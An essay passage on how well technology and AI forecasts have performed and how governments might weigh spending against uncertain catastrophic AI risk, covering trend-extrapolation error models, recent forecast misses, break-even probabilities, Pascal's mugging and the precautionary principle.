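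Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods in 2013 and found that quantitative methods were best for predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen at all. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. Kott and Perconti examined forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and clearly more accurate for information technology than for technology with physical effects.

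Muehlhauser looked for studies like these because his employer, Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that we can learn very little from the studies. He also commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 study from Mullins (2018), who focused on long-range forecasts and registered the design in advance, but Muehlhauser found those results hard to learn from too.

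Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer counts. Others are precise but hard to check. Mullins looked for data to check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, and found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people over 15. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a scorer usually can't tell how confident they were in the forecasts they got wrong.

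It is also hard to judge how difficult the forecasts were. Someone who predicts only that the world's population will keep growing can score nearly 100%, so a success rate means little without a comparison with, say, what a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time. Such comparisons seldom exist, and Muehlhauser did not find the substitutes in the 2013 and 2018 studies convincing. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers.

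Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting comes closest to avoiding these faults. People often cite it as proof that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than that claim had led him to expect, and only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when Tetlock published the results in 2005.

### How far a trend can carry a forecast

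For technologies with a record of yearly costs, there is a better test. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, pretended to stand at many points in the past, forecast the later costs of 53 technologies from the data available at each point, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their method treats progress as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

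Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock that differs each year. The shocks accumulate, unlike scatter around a straight line. In the model, if a shortage raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's expected fall starts from that higher price, with no rebound to the old line.

To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it. The result can be wrong because the estimate of μ is off, an error that grows with every year of the forecast, and because new shocks keep arriving. Together they give:

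average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ term comes from new shocks, which partly cancel, and the τ²/m term comes from the misjudged drift, which does not. The square root of the formula gives the typical error, shown here as a multiple of K:

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 20 yearly changes |
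|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

A short record makes long-range forecasts much less reliable, and forecasters now extrapolate from measurements of AI capability that cover only a few years.

The same numbers also give the error in a forecast of when a cost will reach a given level. For a date about ten years away, the error in years is the error in the logarithm of the cost divided by the size of the yearly drift. In Farmer and Lafond's data, solar panels have a drift of −0.10, or about 10% a year, and a typical shock of 0.15. With their whole record of solar prices, the formula gives a typical error in cost of a factor of 1.7, which is 5.6 years of progress. Transistors improved much faster, with a drift of −0.50 and a typical shock of 0.24. Their cost error is larger, a factor of 2.4, but equals only 1.8 years of progress. The level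 of a rapid trend is harder to forecast, but the date it reaches a given level can still be easier to forecast, which helps explain why people who forecast the arrival of transformative AI like to start from computing power.

Real errors are somewhat larger than these, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. If half of each shock carries over, the typical ten-year error for solar panels grows by about 30%.

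The study began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling, including nuclear electricity. Nuclear power and solar panels both came into use in the late 1950s, and a forecaster at the time could not have known that the price of solar panels would fall about 2,330-fold by 2013 while the cost of nuclear electricity doubled or tripled. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. The random walk model works well once a trend is established, but it does not help predict which new technologies will have one.

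Checking a forecast against a second trend adds less than it seems to. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product firms have made. When one forecast is too high, the other is usually too high by a similar amount. AI forecasters who extend several curves from the same few years should expect their forecasts to share errors in the same way.

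### From a trend to a breakthrough

A cost forecast only has to predict when the curve will reach a chosen price. A forecast of transformative AI also has to estimate how much computing power it requires, which is unknown. Trends can be wrong too, as Cotra's report was about the pace of algorithmic progress, but even perfect trends would leave most of the uncertainty. Suppose errors in the trend could shift the date by three years and errors in the estimated requirement could shift it by ten. If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 10.4 years. Eliminating the trend error would reduce the total only to ten.

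Fermi's team built a reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium, and he could predict almost exactly which layer would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. He had a theory of the reaction and could measure how close the pile was to that threshold. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and it grows if each leads to more than one. At 0.99, only 37% of the neutrons remain after 100 generations, while at 1.01 there are 2.7 times as many as at the start, so a small addition to the pile could turn a dying reaction into a growing one. AI researchers can measure computing power, task length and benchmark scores, but they have no theory for predicting what value of any of them would make an AI able to replace its own developers.

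Sometimes an invention depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, and then a trend may be no guide to when it will arrive. If the idea has a 5% chance of turning up in any given year, the expected wait is twenty years. If thirty years pass without it, the expected wait is still twenty years. A forecaster could therefore call the invention "twenty years away" for decades and be well calibrated, even though the chance of getting it within two years is always about 10%. Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away and the repeated postponement of fusion could both come from honest forecasters in this position. Nobody knows whether AI still needs any ideas of this kind, or how many.

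When AI helps with AI research, the resulting feedback makes the date sensitive to differences too small to measure. In the earlier example, where the time horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling is only 5% shorter, it takes 80 months. The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, because the third doubling takes 3.2 months on one and 3.6 on the other, a difference of eleven days. By the time forecasters can tell which curve they are on, much of the 40 months on the faster one will have passed.

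Funding can also change the pace of progress suddenly, and it often depends on what people expect. In 1934 Szilard estimated that £2,000 would pay for a systematic search through all 92 elements for one that could sustain a chain reaction, but he could not interest other physicists in the idea. A few years later, fear of a German bomb led the American government to spend about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project. A forecaster in 1934 would have had to predict the war as well as the physics. Likewise, a widely believed early date for transformative AI may draw in investment that speeds it up, or persuade governments to slow it down.

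### How recent AI forecasts did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own from a panel he joined in August 2025, with about eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests that readers would have done well to treat a prediction of "six months" from them as six to eighteen months.

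| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

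Todd expected faster progress than most people did on both tests, but he had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030. He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When ability grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score may soon reach a high one. Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

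The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054, nearly thirty years away. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

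Other groups came closer. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 forecasters answering *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median date of December 2035 for AI to solve one alone, with the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. Their median looks far too late, but they gave more than a one-in-four chance to a date before 2030. Anyone who planned around the whole distribution would have been much less surprised than someone who remembered only the median.

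Todd gave the breakthrough a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise, but more slowly than they did. He also thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight. He had a trend to follow but did not know how far it would have to continue before the breakthrough came.

These results don't prove that AI forecasts are always too late. Most of the misses come from one short period and probably have one cause, the failure to expect the faster trend to continue, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. Some forecasters were too early over the same period. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that estimate to 75% in July after more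 data came in. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

AI may soon take over much of the forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to find out how well this carries over to other kinds of question. An unprecedented technology decades away would be hard for AI to forecast, because it would have the same short records as everyone else and no past cases to learn from.

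### Will there be an agreed warning?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there will be no unmistakable sign that transformative AI is close. If he is right, people who are unsure of the date can't wait for such a sign before they start preparing. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care.

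Yudkowsky infers that people in such a room are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting effort. Smoke seeping under a door is a surer sign of fire than a ringing alarm, but everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected plenty of signs that advanced AI was approaching, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment.

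He argued that the date depends on what the leading project knows, and that most researchers do not know its best ideas. He also argued that experts judge how hard a problem is with their present tools, although they will soon have better ones, and that critics can explain away any achievement by deciding that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. At one conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One was a score of 80% to 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, on which the best systems then scored 50% to 60%. Within months, a system reached about 70%.

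His examples include Wright and Fermi, and he anticipates the complaint that he cherry-picked them. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when the wait really was fifty years, but he argues that the statement carries little information. If experts are as likely to say a technology is decades away when it is two years away as when it is fifty years away, their saying so should not change anyone's estimate.

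By the end of 2026 the evidence on this argument is mixed. Yudkowsky imagined that in the last few years before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that AI could not write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, and sceptics point to other weaknesses, such as poor learning on the job. Informed forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, even after OpenAI announced a mathematical result of a kind that researchers had not expected until the 2050s. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* found in July that foreign policy experts disagreed about almost everything to do with AI in 2035. Todd's finding that company leaders were the least wrong also fits the idea that the leading projects have the best information, although leaders who need investors would have been optimistic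 anyway.

Expert opinion has moved gradually. Between Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, for example, the date by which experts expected machines to do every task came forward by 13 years. No single result has persuaded everyone at once, as we would expect if Yudkowsky's argument is right. The argument can't be fully tested until AGI arrives, because a sign that experts agree on could still appear before then.

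Yudkowsky was less accurate in thinking that people would never be able to act on the danger without fear of looking stupid or frightened. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Nearly all of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts, who agreed on little else, thought that governments were failing to keep up. Many people now call for action while still disagreeing about when AGI will arrive, although Yudkowsky had assumed they would need to agree on how near it was before they felt free to do so.

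## Does a chance of catastrophe call for action however small it is?

Many people who want governments to act before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive argue from the stakes. They say that AI has a nonzero chance of causing a catastrophe, that the loss would be vast and, in the case of human extinction, permanent, and that some affordable measure would reduce that chance. They conclude that we should take that measure now, without first settling how likely the catastrophe is.

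The first premise is almost impossible to deny, but it gives the conclusion very little support. An alien invasion also has some chance of happening, and no government should spend 1% of its economy on defences against one. The conclusion depends much more on what the measure costs and how much of the risk it removes.

### The break-even probability

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by its size. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk also removes a tenth of the expected loss, and it is worth taking if that saving is larger than its cost. The lowest probability at which it pays for itself is:

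p* = cost / (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose a programme costs 1% of a year's economic output and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe as bad as losing 20 years' output. The programme breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is p* = 0.01 / (0.1 × 20) = 0.005, or 0.5%. If one expert puts the risk at 2% and another at 20%, both should support the programme, because it returns four times its cost on the first estimate and forty times on the second. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should oppose it, because it would return only 2% of its cost.

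So the answer to "however small?" is no, if we take the words literally. But the threshold can be very low for a cheap measure, and uncomfortably high for one that barely works:

| Cost, as a share of a year's output | Share of risk removed | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20 years' output | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 20 years' output | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 20 years' output | 5% |
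| 1% | 10% | 100 years' output | 0.1% |

The experts at 2% and 20% would still disagree about how much more to do. A second programme that cost 10% of a year's output for the same benefit would have a break-even probability of 5%, so only the expert at 20% should want it. The formula also treats a certain loss of $1 as equal to a 1% chance of losing $100. Most people will pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, which is why they buy insurance, and that preference lowers the break-even probability.

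### What forecasters now expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its LEAP panel from May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities, depending on how fast AI advances before 2030:

| Progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
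|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a smaller disaster driven by AI, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, will happen by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups think that such a disaster, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035.

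Both figures for 2100 are above the 0.5% threshold in the example, and the figure for 2030 with slow progress is well below it. The comparison should include only the risk that a programme can affect. A five-year programme may do little about a danger that appears in 2080, and governments will have other chances to address it.

### How much would it be worth spending?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, extends this reasoning from one programme to a whole national budget. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual American output of $85,000 per person. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to Covid-19, which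 had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, though he grants that few people think 4% was the ideal amount.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either happens at the end of ten years or never does. Spending lowers the risk like this:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is spending and α is how effective spending is. The first dollars reduce the risk the most, and no amount of spending can reduce it below (1 − φ) × δ₀. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the removable part. He places no value on future generations and does not count the benefits of AI.

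The best budget is 15.8% of output a year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The budget falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if one future generation as large as the present one is also valued. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

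The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of only one year of spending instead of ten. If the cost covers all ten years, the risk must be about 10% to justify the 15.8% budget, and at a 1% risk the best budget is zero. The first dollar is then worth spending only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

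That correction weakens Jones's numbers more than his general point. A programme that costs 1% of a year's output, or $850 a person, is worth funding against a 1% risk of extinction as long as it removes a little under a hundredth of that risk. The same spending removes only about a three-hundredth of the risk in Jones's baseline, which is too little to justify the cost, but a tenth in the earlier example. Nobody has good evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, and Jones chose his without any data on past spending.

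The size of the catastrophe matters nearly as much. At $10 million a life, everyone's death would equal the loss of about 118 years' output, and the death of one person in ten, LEAP's threshold, about 12 years' output. A programme that costs 1% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk would break even if the chance of extinction were 0.08%, or if the chance of the smaller catastrophe were 0.85%. LEAP's figures don't show how many of the catastrophes its experts fear would kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

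Of these sums, only the 29.5% budget gives any weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave them out in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, whereas arguments from the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which no democratic government could ask for.

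Companies face a different calculation from governments. If a company pays the full cost of a safety measure but would bear only a hundredth of the loss, its break-even probability in the first example rises from 0.5% to 50%. Jones calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that it may be safer than its rivals and that slowing down alone would change little. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

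### Pascal's mugging

The formula is troubling because a large enough loss can bring the break-even probability as close to zero as anyone likes. Critics compare this with the wager of the seventeenth-century philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shows in *Pascal's mugging* (2009) that the problem doesn't require infinite rewards. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, promising to repay him the next day by magic with extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, and Pascal values his wallet at one day. The expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

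Most people think Pascal has made a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks sensible. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that the ticket works is below one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

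Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has one of three unattractive results. A "reckless" theory ranks a minute chance of a big enough prize above any certain good. A "timid" theory sometimes implies that avoiding a tiny drop in the probability of a prize is better than increasing the prize without limit. The third result is that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The same three options arise with harms, where Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend, because further years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less as they add up.

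Some philosophers accept the reckless answer, which they call fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, admits that it is counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. Suppose someone refuses a long shot in favour of a modest certain benefit, and is also very unsure how much good and bad happened in ancient Egypt. If that uncertainty has the right shape, including it in the total value of each option makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach every possible level of total value, and more likely to reach some. Even a person who dislikes long shots should then prefer it, so their choice depends on their uncertainty about a past that neither option can change.

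In another version, set in the ancient Indus Valley, the person could resolve the uncertainty with years of research. They already know that, whatever they found, they would then judge the long shot no better than the safe option. Yet until they do the research, they have to rank the long shot higher. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. Others will see it as a reason to distrust any rule that adds up value across all of history.

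A government can decide what to do about AI without resolving this dispute. Even the smallest of LEAP's median figures, 0.08%, is eight trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger of keeping his promise. The example also limited the loss, and with that limit, a programme that removed a tenth of a one-in-10-quadrillion risk would be worth less than one cent to the whole United States. Such tiny probabilities matter only if the loss is unlimited, which it may be if it includes every life that could ever follow. Martin Weitzman's theorem about climate catastrophe raises a similar difficulty.

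The objection has more force against individuals, because what matters for a choice is the chance of making a difference, which can be far smaller than the chance of catastrophe. If a $310 billion programme removes a tenth of a 1% risk and every dollar helps equally, a person who gives $100 has about one chance in three trillion of preventing the disaster. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a new mugging from realistic chances of this kind, in which everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's future. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives the usual reply, which is that one voter almost never decides an election, but few people conclude that voting is a swindle. The comparison seems fair when many people contribute to a project that would be worth funding as a whole. It doesn't support contributing to a project that would be very unlikely to succeed even if everybody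 joined in.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, and that no existing estimate of extinction risk can provide one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and no one has a theory from which to deduce its probability. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of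 the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good except that they never give a figure below 1%. The second could exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better under a standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, since people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

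These are strong reasons not to treat 3% as a measurement. But the break-even test requires only that the probability be above a certain level, and for some measures even the lower estimates are. The superforecasters' 0.38% is more than four times the break-even probability of 0.08% for a programme that costs 1% of a year's output and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction. But it is far below the 2.4% needed to justify spending the first dollar in the corrected version of Jones's baseline. The unreliability of the estimates therefore matters most for measures that are expensive or have weak effects.

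Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are worth adopting for their other benefits alone, so they are justified however small the chance of catastrophe is. They also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in the comments on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He added that policies should also hold up if the risk is high. His objection seems right. A government that does nothing also exposes people to a risk they could reasonably refuse, so inaction needs justification too.

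Some of the disagreement may come from expressing two kinds of uncertainty as one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points to a study in which a group of sceptics gave an estimate of 0.1% and a group of worried people gave 25%. He describes a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the probability of rolling a star at one in three. But given what you have seen, it could be anywhere from one in six, which he calls your Belief, to four in six, which he calls the Plausibility. The gap between them is ignorance, and seeing the other three faces would close it.

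Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance. Two experts may both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, one with firm evidence that it is unlikely and the other with almost no evidence either way. He wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers can help with the break-even test. If Belief and Plausibility are taken as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities, a measure is clearly worth taking when its break-even point is below both, and clearly not worth taking when it is above both. If the break-even point falls between them, as it often will with AI, policymakers need some rule for acting in ignorance.

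### Rules for acting in ignorance

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen came close to saying that we should carry on as normal until someone proves there is a danger. His advice was to "take the plunge". He argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that extinction is one distant possibility among many. He thinks that people who dwell on that possibility talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society holds together.

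Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers three ways to strengthen Cowen's case. The first is that inventions have a good safety record, since none of the hundred or so major ones since the start of farming has killed everybody. Alexander counters that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which gives a base rate of nearly 100%, and the figures give no reason to prefer one comparison over the other. The second is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance, but anyone could then lower the estimate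 by thinking up more outcomes. The third is that we should treat the chance as zero until someone proves otherwise, but a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to feel safe, but inferring disaster from it would be as bad as the inference he attacks. His own rule for total uncertainty is also shaky. He would give a 50% chance to any statement about which we know nothing, so the chances of "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill half of us" and "AI will kill nobody" would add up to 150%. His 33% estimate for extinction rests on arguments about AI, and those arguments deserve the scrutiny.

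The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, covers several rules that fall in between. Governments adopted its weak form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out the safe uncertainty fallacy but sets no threshold for how likely the damage must be. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective still requires the break-even test, and therefore at least a rough probability.

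The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Applied to AI, it would stop developers from building more powerful systems until they had shown them to be safe. This doesn't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, but critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that a ban can also do serious harm. If advanced AI would cure diseases, many people might die because it was stopped, and nobody can prove that they wouldn't. A rule against every action that could lead to catastrophe would then forbid both building AI and banning it. The strong form gives clear guidance only when one option is plainly safer, or when only one could do permanent harm.

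### Risks on the other side

The best answer to Pascal's mugger may be that some other stranger, with equal powers, might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. With no evidence for either story, the two chances cancel. The risks from AI do not cancel so neatly, because there are arguments and some evidence on each side, but they still have to go into the same calculation. If a measure delays useful AI, the value of what people lose belongs with its cost:

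p* = (cost + benefits lost through delay) / (share of risk removed × loss)

Suppose the programme in the first example also delays AI by a year, and a year of better AI would have been worth 5% of output. The break-even probability rises from 0.5% to (0.01 + 0.05) / (0.1 × 20), or 3%. That is above LEAP's 2% for slow progress and below its 10% for rapid progress, so whether the programme is worthwhile now depends on which of the two experts is right. For research that doesn't delay AI, the break-even probability stays at 0.5%.

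The benefits could be much larger than 5%. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. He found that they might accept quite a large risk if AI also lowered death rates, because people who will die anyway have much to gain from living longer. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a commentary on that paper, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and of getting some growth without advanced AI. Both options weaken the case for accepting high risks. Delay usually only postpones the benefits, although people who die in the meantime lose them.

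A measure might also backfire. If it has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, it removes only 2% of the risk on average, and the break-even probability in the first example rises fivefold, to 2.5%. Opponents can therefore greatly weaken the case for restrictions by showing that restrictions have a substantial chance of making things worse, without proving that they will.

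Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this objection into a series of claims and find some of them weak. One is that fear of extinction has increased investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and it probably explains some of the fear as well. Even if the fear had attracted money, some of that money could go towards present problems. Where the two concerns do compete for the same staff or parliamentary time, the present harm left unaddressed counts against acting on the risk of extinction.

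### What if nobody knows whether the measures work?

The expected benefit of a measure depends as much on the share of the risk it would remove as on the probability of catastrophe, but public argument concentrates on the probability. The share has even less evidence behind it. Forecasters have given thousands of estimates of the danger, while hardly anyone has estimated how much of it a given programme would remove.

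Doubt about whether the programme would work raises the break-even probability steeply. Suppose the 1% programme has only a one-in-ten chance of removing a tenth of the risk, and otherwise does nothing. On average it then removes a hundredth of the risk, so the break-even probability is 5% instead of 0.5%. On most of LEAP's figures, a government should then refuse to pay for it.

But the government could first test whether the programme works. Suppose a trial would settle the question for a hundredth of the cost of the full programme. The government pays 0.01% of a year's output for the trial and has a one-in-ten chance of going on to spend the full 1%, so the expected cost falls from 1% of a year's output to 0.11%. The expected benefit is the same, so the break-even probability falls from 5% to 0.55%. Someone who thinks the full programme is a waste of money given what is known today can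 still have good reason to pay for the trial. The saving depends on getting a reliable answer while there is still time to carry out the programme.

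## What does the comparison with an asteroid support?

People who want to start preparing early for transformative AI often compare it to an asteroid. If one were going to hit Earth in forty years, nobody would wait thirty-nine years before working on a defence. The comparison is sound about timing, because whether there is time to test a programme and then carry it out depends on how long the programme takes as well as when transformative AI arrives. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and have tested a way to change it, and nobody can yet do anything similar for AI.

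### Russell's reply to Ng

In 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered him in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. Russell argues that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He expects that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, a worldwide emergency project would begin at once, because nobody could say how long a defence would take to develop.

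Russell also thinks the Mars comparison is misleading. The worry about Mars sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily to make AI more capable. He compares their efforts to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

His argument comes down to a simple rule:

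latest start = arrival date − lead time

The lead time is how long a preparation takes from the decision to begin until it works. If a preparation takes twenty years and AGI arrives in 2036, the last year to begin was 2016, when Ng made his remark. Someone who correctly predicted in 2016 that AGI was twenty years away could therefore have been wrong to say it was too early to worry.

When the date is unknown, the rule gives a probability instead of a deadline:

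chance of being too late = probability of arrival before (start date + lead time)

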